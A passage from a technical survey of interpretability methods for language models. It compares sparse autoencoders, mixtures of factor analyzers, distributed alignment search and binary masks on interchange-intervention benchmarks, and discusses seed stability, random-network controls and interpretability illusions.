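where $\pi_k$ is the weight of region *k* and $\Psi$ is the noise variance of each coordinate. Training minimizes the average of $-\log p(h)$, so it favours regions that make the recorded vectors probable. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a new vector belongs to each region, and the vector becomes a centre plus an offset, or a weighted blend of several such pairs.

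Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region, each on 100 million hidden vectors from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. One region in Llama covers the word "National" in different contexts. Pushing a hidden vector along one of this region's directions makes words such as "League" and "Football" more likely, and pushing it along another favours "Commission" and "Congress". Individual directions are still arbitrary, as they were in the carry plane, because rotating them within their subspace leaves the fitted model's probabilities unchanged.

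They also report that people or a language model could interpret 96% of an average MFA decomposition, weighted by size, against 29% for SAEs. These figures are a poor basis for choosing a method, because the judging differed. For SAE units, a language model decided whether a ready-made description fitted the passage. For MFA offsets, human annotators looked for a concept that a vector's nearest neighbours shared and its farthest ones lacked, which is probably an easier standard to meet.

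In their standard forms, none of the three training objectives contains a term for the carry or any other named concept, and none uses the network's output. Training needs only the hidden vectors, so it can't distinguish a feature that later layers use from one they ignore.

### Ablating and patching units

Causal evidence has to come from separate experiments on the trained units. The simplest experiment is to remove a unit and see what changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that is active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, which is consistent with the unit helping to predict possessives and contractions such as "let's".

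They also copied units between inputs. If *F* is the set of chosen units, the network continues the base run from

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i \in F}\left(c_i(s) - c_i(b)\right) f_i,$$

where $c_i(b)$ and $c_i(s)$ are the strengths of unit *i* on the base and the source. The base might be "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the source the same text with Vanessa in Bob's place. An algorithm ranked the units by how much patching them moved the model's predictions towards those of the source run, using 50 examples. In one layer of the larger model, a few SAE units moved the predictions as far as a larger number of principal components did.

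This shows that the SAE represents the difference between the two sentences with fewer parts. It doesn't show that any part holds a particular variable, because the target was the source run's complete output, and copying the entire hidden vectors would match it too. The ranking also depended on the model's outputs for this task, so the choice of units from the unsupervised dictionary was itself supervised.

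### Selecting features with a mask

Binary masking (DBM) selects features by testing them against an explicit causal model. It works on any list of features, including SAE units, principal components, MFA parts and the hidden vector's raw coordinates. The procedure for the carry is as follows.

1. **Freeze the featurizer.** The SAE, or whatever supplies the features, no longer changes.
2. **State the hypothesis and build pairs.** This works exactly as in DAS.
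3. **Give each feature a switch.** Feature *i* gets a learned number $\theta_i$, which determines a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. **Mix the features.** The program computes the features on both inputs and blends them according to the mask.
5. **Finish the run.** The program converts the blended features back into a hidden vector, with the SAE's reconstruction error added, and lets the network produce an answer.
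6. **Train the switches.** Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $\theta_i$ to minimize the same cross-entropy as in DAS.
7. **Round and test.** The investigator rounds the mask to zeros and ones and measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In the usual form of the method, the blend and the mask are

$$u' = (1 - m)\circ u_b + m \circ u_s, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\theta_i / T),$$

where $u_b$ and $u_s$ are the features on the base and the source, $\circ$ multiplies them entry by entry, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and *T* is a temperature. (*MIB* prints only the term with $u_s$. Read literally, that would set every unselected feature to zero, while an interchange intervention leaves it at its base value.) Mueller and colleagues lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 during training. A switch with $\theta_i$ = 0.5 starts at 0.62, meaning that the program copies 62% of the difference,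 and ends at practically 1. They add no penalty for selecting many features, so the mask can be large.

"SAE plus mask" is unsupervised only in how it constructs the candidates. Steps 2 and 6 require supervision because the mask, like DAS, needs a causal model, a named variable and counterfactual pairs with predicted answers. For addition, Mueller and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples.

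Unlike DAS, a mask can't rotate its candidate directions. If the candidates were raw coordinates, it would fail on the toy network that stored its two inputs at a 20-degree tilt. An SAE could solve this problem if it had a unit along the right direction. A failed mask may therefore mean only that the dictionary lacks the right unit.

### Whether the same units come back

If an SAE finds the network's own features, training it again from a different random start should give the same units. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the units themselves. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both runs used the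 same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

The order of units in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other and maximises the average similarity. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The two SAEs shared 42% of their units. For SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the units appeared in only one. Many of these had good descriptions, so a single training run misses interpretable units that another would find.

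Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries than in larger ones, and more in SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs. These differences may explain why some earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a unit stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the units were stable and 10% unstable, and an average unit reappeared in about 75% of the runs. That 75% can't be compared directly with the earlier 42%, because the dictionary was half the size and the test didn't use the encoder.

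Unstable units also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen units from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the model. They removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones, because unstable units are active less often, but removing the unstable units still worsened predictions less. Of the descriptions of unstable units, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable units. More training reduced the share of unstable units, but it had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

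Stability also depends on the SAE's design. An SAE with the older penalty and about the same number of active units had only 0.3% unstable units, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from units that recurred across many runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

They attribute much of the instability to the geometry of the unstable units, which span similar subspaces in different runs even when the individual directions differ. The same instability appears in an artificial example where 20 of 100 true features lie in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but units for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the hidden vector's 768, which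 is much too large to count as a location for one concept.

A unit's index therefore means little by itself in a localization claim. An investigator who reports that a certain unit holds the carry should check whether an SAE trained with another seed has a similar unit, and whether that unit passes the same intervention tests.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A stricter check is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing the trained models with three random versions. One version was the model before training. The other two had newly drawn weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input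 tokens). As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They sampled 100 units per SAE and had a language model describe them. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

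Units in a random network can be interpretable because the input text is interpretable. Even random layers turn the same token into similar vectors, so a unit can respond reliably to one word, and describing the unit as a detector for that word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In the trained models, this number grew in later layers, as one would expect if the units there represented more abstract properties. In the random models, units mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs learn something extra from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

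Seed stability does separate trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable units fell sharply, although automated interpretation could still give high scores. This partly answers the worry about random networks. But all the seeds share the same training data and loss, so a unit could also recur because it captures common variation in the hidden vectors, whether or not later layers use it.

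Korznikov and colleagues kept the network's trained weights but held some of the SAE's weights at random values. They trained these SAEs, each with 73,728 units, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then used a binary mask to edit facts about cities. The score averages how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

| SAE | Score for editing city facts |
|---|---|
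| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions frozen at random values | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.63 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random values | 0.73, and up to 0.78 with more active units |

In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the fully trained SAE gained roughly twice as much over a no-change baseline as SAEs with frozen parts did. That baseline is about 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would fail to change the target but leave everything else alone. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that editing performance alone can't distinguish learned features from random ones.

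The variant that did match it wasn't very random. Its directions could move until their cosine similarity with their starting directions fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length one has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, completely random directions did better than no edit. Supervised training of a mask with 73,728 switches can produce a partly successful intervention even from poor directions, so some of a successful edit's effect is due to the mask.

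### Steering with a feature

Another common test is to steer the network with a feature and judge the text it produces. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, does this for many concepts. Mueller and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs compare poorly even with simple steering methods.

Shafran and colleagues used its scoring procedure to compare MFA centres with SAE units. They steered the models at 15 strengths and generated eight continuations of "I think that" at each strength. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so text that is full of the concept but unreadable gets 0, and ratings of 2 and 1 give 1.33.

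On Gemma-2-2B, the median score for MFA centres was about double that for SAE units. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, apart from some weaker results in layer 8. But ReFT-r1, which learns directions for given concepts from training examples, beat all the unsupervised methods, and so did a simple prompt stating that the following sentences would discuss the concept.

The success of the prompt shows what this kind of score measures. A prompt identifies no feature at all, yet it controls the text better than any of the unsupervised features. Steering towards an MFA centre has a related problem. The formula is

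$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu_k,$$

so as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the centre replaces the whole hidden vector. That may be an effective way to change the topic, but it doesn't isolate one.

A low steering score isn't conclusive evidence against a unit either. Shafran and colleagues tested 250 randomly chosen SAE units per layer and based their descriptions on the passages that activate them most strongly. But a unit may respond to one thing and promote another when added to the hidden vector. The apostrophe unit, for example, responds to apostrophes but promotes "s". Choosing units by their measured effect on the output would be a fairer test of how well SAEs can steer, though it would reintroduce supervision in selecting them.

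Even a perfect steering score would not show whether the network itself uses the feature. For example, a network might output the sum of two stored numbers, $h_1 + h_2$, while its earlier layers always leave $h_2$ at 0. Adding 3 to either number raises the output by 3, so steering works equally well on both, although the network never stores information in $h_2$. An interchange intervention on $h_2$ would reveal the difference, because copying its value from any real input replaces 0 with 0 and leaves the output unchanged.

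## Which method scores best when all are tested on the same variables?

The scores so far come from different networks, tasks and measures, so we can't use them to rank the methods. To do that, we would need to test every method on the same variables and the same base and source pairs, and use one rule to decide whether a swap worked.

### Early comparisons

Researchers began to run such comparisons in 2024. Huang and colleagues' RAVEL tested methods on facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities in Llama2-7B. Multi-task DAS came first, ahead of masks, principal components and an SAE. *CausalGym*, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), tested methods on grammar in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each grammatical distinction, Arora and colleagues used each method to find one direction whose swap would make a model continue the sentence with a different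 word. DAS did better than linear probes and the other methods.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They trained a binary mask to pick units that would change a city's country in the model's answers without changing its continent, or the reverse. For comparison, they trained the same kind of mask on the model's raw neurons and used DAS as an upper reference. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

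### The benchmark's variables and methods

Mueller and colleagues extended this kind of test to several tasks and larger models in one track of their benchmark. (The benchmark's other track ranks methods for finding circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour.) An entrant in the causal-variable track supplies a featurizer and states which features, at which place, hold a given variable. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training. The variables include these:

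| Task | Causal variable | Expected result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Position of the correct answer | The base's own letter at the source's position |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer token | The source's letter |
| Facts about cities (RAVEL) | Continent, country or language | A new value for that attribute and the old value for the others |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | The base's sum with the source's carry |

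The results here are for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. For each variable, Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with binary masks over three kinds of candidate features: the hidden vector's raw coordinates (its neurons), its principal components, and the units of public SAEs. Their simplest baseline copies the full hidden vector and needs no training.

Mueller and colleagues conclude in their abstract that DAS performs best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. The scores for answer position on Gemma-2 illustrate both findings. The scores are IIA percentages, first averaged over the layers and then at each method's best layer.

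| Method | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 93 |
| Mask on neurons | 63 | 84 |
| Mask on SAE units | 51 | 65 |
| Full vector | 44 | 77 |

DAS scores highest in both columns, by 14 points on average and by 9 at the best layer. Of the bottom two methods, the SAE mask scores 7 points higher than full-vector copying on average but 12 points lower at the best layer.

### Why the two summaries disagree

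The earlier multiple-choice example shows how that can happen. The base's answer is D, and the source's answer is R, the second of the source's options. Copying only the position should therefore produce B, the base's second option.

Suppose the investigator copies the full hidden vector at the last token of the prompt. In an early layer, that vector may not yet contain any information about the answer, so copying it changes nothing and the model still answers D. In a late layer, the vector may already hold the letter R, so the model answers R. In between, there may be a layer where the vector holds "second option" but the model has not yet looked up the letter. Copying the vector there makes the model look up the second option among the base's letters and answer B.

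Full-vector copying can therefore do well in a few layers and badly in the rest, which fits a best score of 77 and an average of 44. From those few layers, the investigator learns roughly when the model holds the position, but not which part of the vector holds it.

A method that selects features can raise its average in two ways. In layers where the vector holds the position along with other information, such as the letter, it may pick out the position. In layers where the variable is absent, it can limit the damage. For example, if the second option is correct in both questions, the expected output is the base's own answer, so a method that copies nothing will pass. Copying the full vector in a late layer would fail the same pair because it would bring over the source's letter.

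The best layer's score is the more natural summary for a claim about location, because such a claim requires the variable to be in a certain place, not everywhere. A low average across layers might mean only that the model uses the variable in a few of them. But the best-layer score is the maximum of many scores, so it favours a method with erratic results over a steady one, and it rewards full-vector copying for being applied at the right layer. A reader who sees only the best-layer column or only the average column could reasonably draw the wrong conclusion about whether SAE units help.

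At the best layer, copying the whole vector scores 77 without isolating anything, so that is the useful baseline for the other methods. DAS scores 16 points above it, while the SAE mask, at 65, scores 12 points below it. The mask could have selected every unit, which would have copied the whole vector except for the difference in reconstruction error. Either the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct contains information the model needs for this task, or the mask's training missed a better selection.

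A best-layer score can be very misleading, as it is for the answer token. After the last layer, the network computes its next word from the final token's hidden vector alone. Copying that vector from source to base therefore makes the model give the source run's answer, R, which the answer-token hypothesis also predicts. Because the benchmark discards questions that the model gets wrong, full-vector copying can score 100 here without isolating anything.

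No method can improve on that 100, so scores at the best layer can't show the benefit of finding a smaller location. IIA also doesn't measure the location's size. A single direction that scored 100 would be a much more specific finding than a vector of thousands of numbers with the same score, but the two would rank equally on the leaderboard. For the answer token, an investigator should therefore look at earlier layers or report how many dimensions the method needed.

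### City facts and the carry

The city task is harder to pass by copying everything, because half of its base prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. Shafran and colleagues compare the benchmark's scores with those of their own mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the space of hidden vectors into regions. The table gives the best scores they report for each method, in percent. The methods based on principal components (PCA), SAE units and neurons all use a mask.

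| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Neurons | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
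| Llama-3.1: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

(Some of the copied scores differ by up to about three points from another version of the benchmark paper. That is why the mask on neurons has 82.1 for answer position here and 84 above.)

Of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested, DAS scores highest in all eight rows. SAE units beat neurons in only two rows, both on Gemma-2, by 2.0 points for continent and 0.9 for language. On Llama-3.1, neurons score higher in every row. SAE units and principal components each beat the other in four rows. SAEs take a lot of compute to train, but they have no consistent advantage here over neurons, which need no training, or over principal components, a standard statistical rotation.

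The scores for city facts make the methods look better than they are, because a swap that changes nothing already scores about 50, as in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test. A swap that replaces the whole city also scores about 50, because it changes the other attributes along with the targeted one. On Gemma-2, DAS covers 68% of the distance from 50 to a perfect score for continent, but only 35% for country, compared with 12% for the SAE mask. Principal components score 53, which is barely better than changing nothing.

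Country and language were also the pair that all five supervised methods struggled to separate in Huang and colleagues' original study, and the same difficulty appears in the benchmark's results for two newer models. DAS therefore scores highest in these rows without cleanly locating either attribute. A score of 64 or 68 is much too low to support a claim such as "this subspace is the model's representation of a city's country".

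Scores are worse for the carry. All the methods do poorly, and DAS doesn't have the top score on Gemma-2. The numbers in the arithmetic column also differ between versions of the benchmark paper, so it is unwise to rank the methods by small differences there. The low scores may not reflect flaws in the methods. If the models don't add numbers the way schoolchildren do, there may be no carry to find, and a good method should fail. The benchmark can't show whether a method missed the carry or the model had none.

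### Does the mixture method beat DAS?

MFA scores higher than DAS on continent in both models, by 1.5 points on Gemma-2 and 0.5 on Llama-3.1, but lower on the other three variables in both. On Llama-3.1 it trails by only 1.8 points for language and 1.3 for country, compared with 5.7 and 7.7 on Gemma-2. The gap is largest for answer position, at 11.8 points on Gemma-2 and 21.2 on Llama-3.1, where MFA also scores lower than a mask on neurons or on principal components.

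Shafran and colleagues describe MFA as often competitive with DAS. That is fair for city facts on Llama-3.1, but not for the multiple-choice questions. They also write that MFA consistently improves on the unsupervised baselines, but it scores lower than principal components on answer position in Llama-3.1. MFA does beat SAEs in all eight rows, by 3.9 to 15.3 points.

For these tests, Shafran and colleagues selected among MFA's centres and offsets with the same kind of supervised mask that the benchmark applies to SAE units. In the simplest case, the base belongs entirely to a region with centre $\mu_1$ and the source to one with centre $\mu_2$. If the mask selects only the numbers for region membership, the intervention gives

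$$h' = h_b + \mu_2 - \mu_1,$$

so it moves the vector from one centre to the other and keeps its offset. If most European cities were in the first region and most Asian cities in the second, this would change the continent and preserve at least some of what distinguishes one city from another.

An ablation on Gemma-2 supports this account. When Shafran and colleagues allowed the mask to select only the centres, the scores for city facts hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. For answer position, the same restriction cut the score from 80 to 39. The model must therefore represent much of the answer's position as variation within a region, possibly because the vectors at the end of similarly worded questions are close together whatever the correct answer.

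A city's continent seems to correspond to a region of the space, and copying a vector's region locates the continent about as well as a direction trained for the purpose. This is more interesting than a lead of a fraction of a point over DAS. The fixed linear subspace that DAS uses may not be the best description of such a variable, even where DAS gets the same score.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Shafran and colleagues trained the MFA for these tests on the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the public SAEs were trained on general text. Some of MFA's advantage over SAEs may therefore come from having seen hundreds of relevant hidden vectors and no irrelevant ones. Training an SAE on the same examples would show how much. Second, Shafran and colleagues report MFA's results on the benchmark's validation examples but took the other methods' results from the benchmark paper.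 That difference could easily account for a lead of 0.5 or 1.5 points, even before considering sampling error.

MFA scores close to DAS on facts about cities but well below it on answer position. It scores highest among the methods here that construct their candidates without labels.

### Finding a concept and changing only that concept

A method gets a high IIA only if it finds features that the network uses. Researchers sometimes compare methods by an easier standard, how well a feature's activity matches a label. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether methods that succeed by that standard also succeed at interventions.

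The researchers generated sentences with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences in which each choice has a given probability. Each sentence was labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. Because the sentences were artificial, the researchers could control how often concepts occurred together, for instance by including more science sentences with a positive sentiment. A method that had learned only the combination would then struggle to tell the two concepts apart.

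They tested several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with linear probes as the supervised comparison. The main score was the mean correlation coefficient. To calculate it, the investigator finds the unit whose activity correlates best with each concept and averages these best correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{j \in Z}\max_i\; \mathrm{corr}(f_i, z_j),$$

where *Z* is the set of concepts, $z_j$ is the label for concept *j*, and $f_i$ is the activity of unit *i*. (For a concept with several values, such as positive, neutral and negative sentiment, they calculated a correlation for each value and averaged those first.) A score of 1 would mean that every concept had a unit of its own that tracked it perfectly.

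Probes did better than SAEs, generally by a substantial margin, until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Mueller, Lee and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. The benchmark's results also suggest this, although here the supervised method is a probe and the test involves no intervention.

The score penalizes SAEs in one respect, because it considers only the single best unit for each concept, while an SAE may divide the concept among many. Mueller, Lee and colleagues confirmed this splitting with probes that could read only a small number of units. The probes generally needed about ten units before their accuracy stopped rising. A binary mask can select all ten, so the benchmark doesn't penalize splitting in the same way.

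To describe the problem more exactly, they also measured disentanglement and completeness. Disentanglement is high when a unit helps to predict only one concept. For a unit *i* whose importance for the four concepts adds up to 1, it is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{i,j}\log_4 R_{i,j},$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is the unit's importance for concept *j*. A unit that matters for one concept alone scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same idea in the other direction and is high when a single unit carries the concept. The SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most units were specific to one concept, but most concepts needed several units.

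On that evidence, steering the best unit for sentiment should change the sentiment but not the tense. In practice, Mueller, Lee and colleagues found that steering often affected several concepts, even with their artificial sentences, where an SAE has fewer things to separate than in ordinary text.

They then distinguish selectivity from disjointness, which means that the effects of two features don't interact. Suppose steering one feature raises a score for positive sentiment by 2 and a score for past tense by 1, and steering another raises only the past-tense score, by 3. If steering both raises the scores by 2 and 4, their effects add up, so the features are disjoint. The first feature is still a poor control for sentiment, because it also changes the tense. In the experiments, the features had almost no interaction effects, yet steering one could affect unrelated concepts.

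A unit can respond to one thing and promote another, as the apostrophe unit does. For example, a unit active only on positive sentences may change the tense when an investigator adds its direction to the hidden vector. So ranking features by how well they match labels can't replace ranking them by the effects of intervening on them. For the same reason, the half of the city task in which the answer should stay the same is worth keeping in any comparison.

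### Is the comparison fair?

DAS's training optimizes the quantity that the benchmark scores, and a common complaint is that this is why it wins. But the masks train on the same objective and the same kind of pairs, so this doesn't explain why DAS beats them. The difference between DAS and a mask on neurons is that DAS can rotate its axes.

The mathematics makes a win over neurons close to inevitable. If a mask selects *k* neurons, the intervention is

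$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b),$$

where *P* keeps the chosen coordinates of the difference and sets the rest to zero. This is a DAS intervention whose *k* directions happen to point along the neurons' own axes. The same goes for a mask on *k* principal components, and copying the full vector is the case in which *k* equals the length of the vector. With a large enough subspace and perfect training, DAS could always match these methods on the training pairs, because their solutions are among the ones it can choose.

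We therefore learn little from the mere fact that DAS beats neurons, but the size of the gap indicates how far the variable's location departs from the network's own axes. For answer position in Gemma-2, the gap is about 9 points at the best layer, so a set of ordinary neurons already achieves most of DAS's score. When DAS loses to a mask on neurons or principal components, the cause must be practical, such as too small a subspace, training that stopped at a poor solution, or directions that fit the training pairs but failed on new ones. This applies to the carry variable in Gemma-2 if one of those masks scores higher than DAS there.

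DAS has no guaranteed advantage over SAE units or MFA regions. Their encoders are not linear, so intervening on them need not be equivalent to swapping any fixed subspace. MFA scores higher than DAS for continent. Some entries in a later shared task on the benchmark also use non-linear featurizers, but the extra freedom creates another problem.

A stronger objection is that the SAEs were trained on ordinary text, in which a model rarely has to choose between options K, R, T and W, and with a loss that gives rare features little weight. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (ICLR 2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested SAEs under more favourable conditions. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They trained some SAEs on such sentences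 and others on general web text.

For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary. They chose the properties that matter in this task, such as the two names and their order, and gave each value of a property its own vector. The simplest way to get the vector for "Mary" is to average the activations over sentences where Mary is the right answer and subtract the average over all sentences. An investigator can then change the name by subtracting the vector for "Mary" and adding the one for another name. Makelov and colleagues measured how well editing a few SAE units could make the same change.

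Newer kinds of SAE, including TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary at both separating the properties and controlling the model. This is a much better result than SAEs got on the benchmark, but the supervised dictionary was easier to match than DAS, because averages over labelled sentences don't use the network's output the way DAS does. The study also covers only one small model and one heavily studied task. It shows that a well-chosen SAE can support precise edits, and that a poor result for one public SAE shouldn't count against SAEs in general.

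Makelov and colleagues also identified two problems with SAE training. The first, which they call occlusion, is that an SAE can miss a property that affects the model's answer because another property changes the activations slightly more. The second is that an SAE can split a simple yes-or-no property into many small units that are harder to interpret. Both problems result from a loss that rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so more relevant training data may not fix them.

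In the study by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, SAEs trained on artificial sentences identified the four concepts about as well as public SAEs trained on much larger collections of natural text. One design, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations instead of from single activations, did better than the public SAEs on Pythia-70M but not on Gemma-2-2B. Its scores stayed steady even when two concepts always occurred together. These results suggest that having data about the right concepts mattered less than one might expect, and the design of the SAE mattered more. They only cover how well units match labels, though, and may not hold for IIA.

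The benchmark also tests only variables that somebody has already named, a limit that no better SAE could remove. Researchers usually train an SAE in the hope of finding something nobody thought to look for, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. If an SAE contained a clear unit for an unexpected quantity in the multiple-choice task, its score for answer position would not change. The comparison also leaves out what each method requires, including whether it can learn useful features without labelled pairs.

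Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a "skyline", a reference for how well a method can be expected to do when the variable and the training pairs are available. It is therefore unsurprising that an SAE scores lower, and the gap shows how much the SAE loses by not being made for the variable. MFA's results for continent show that DAS isn't a strict ceiling, and a low skyline for a variable like the carry may mean only that the hypothesis is wrong.

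SAEs' poor scores against neurons are harder to excuse, because both sets of candidates exist before anyone names a variable, and both get the same supervised mask and training pairs. SAEs take a great deal of computation to train and are meant to provide better units than the network's own coordinates. For the variables in the table, the public SAEs did so in two of eight cases.

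## Can a method pass the causal test and still be wrong?

The benchmark's scores support a localization claim only if high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that the network itself uses the features in question. DAS searches for any subspace that raises IIA, and its training objective does not depend on how the swap produces the right answer.

### Swapping along a diagonal

Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 for every real input. So the network can't be using this vector to convey the concept.

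If the base has the vector (−1, 0) and the source has the vector (1, 0), they differ by (2, 0). The part of that difference along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is (1, 1). If DAS has learned this direction, the swap changes the base's vector to (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| What the investigator copies | Resulting vector | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
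| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | No |
| Component along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

If the base and source trade places, the swap gives (0, −1), and if both have the same value, nothing changes. The second coordinate always ends up with the sign the hypothesis predicts. Such a subspace could score 100%, even on new pairs, although the network never sends the concept along this path.

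In the earlier example of a network that adds two stored numbers, one of which is always 0, an interchange intervention revealed that the constant number was unused. This works only when the investigator swaps that number by itself. If the investigator swaps along a tilted direction, which mixes the two numbers, variation in the other number moves the constant one away from 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. They call a direction like the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and one like the second "dormant".

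They expect the problem mainly in a language model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. An MLP computes a long list of numbers and compresses it with a matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, before adding the result to the residual stream, the running hidden vector that all layers share. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer list have no effect on anything that follows, and there are many possible disconnected directions.

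### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with a task they later used for SAEs. The model should complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads (components that move information between token positions) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

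Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one inside that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. The base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. This preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities. A fall of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

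| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

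As in the two-coordinate example, a single direction in the MLP clearly affected the preference, but the whole vector did not shift it the intended way. Removing the disconnected part of the direction removed most of the effect. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the MLP has learned anything about the order of names.

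The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. Everything the model computes at that token position passes through the residual stream, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass it. But even there, one direction changed more answers than the whole vector did. The two cases may differ partly in degree.

They found a stronger effect with facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS could find an MLP direction that made the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the change, and swapping the whole MLP vector did almost nothing.

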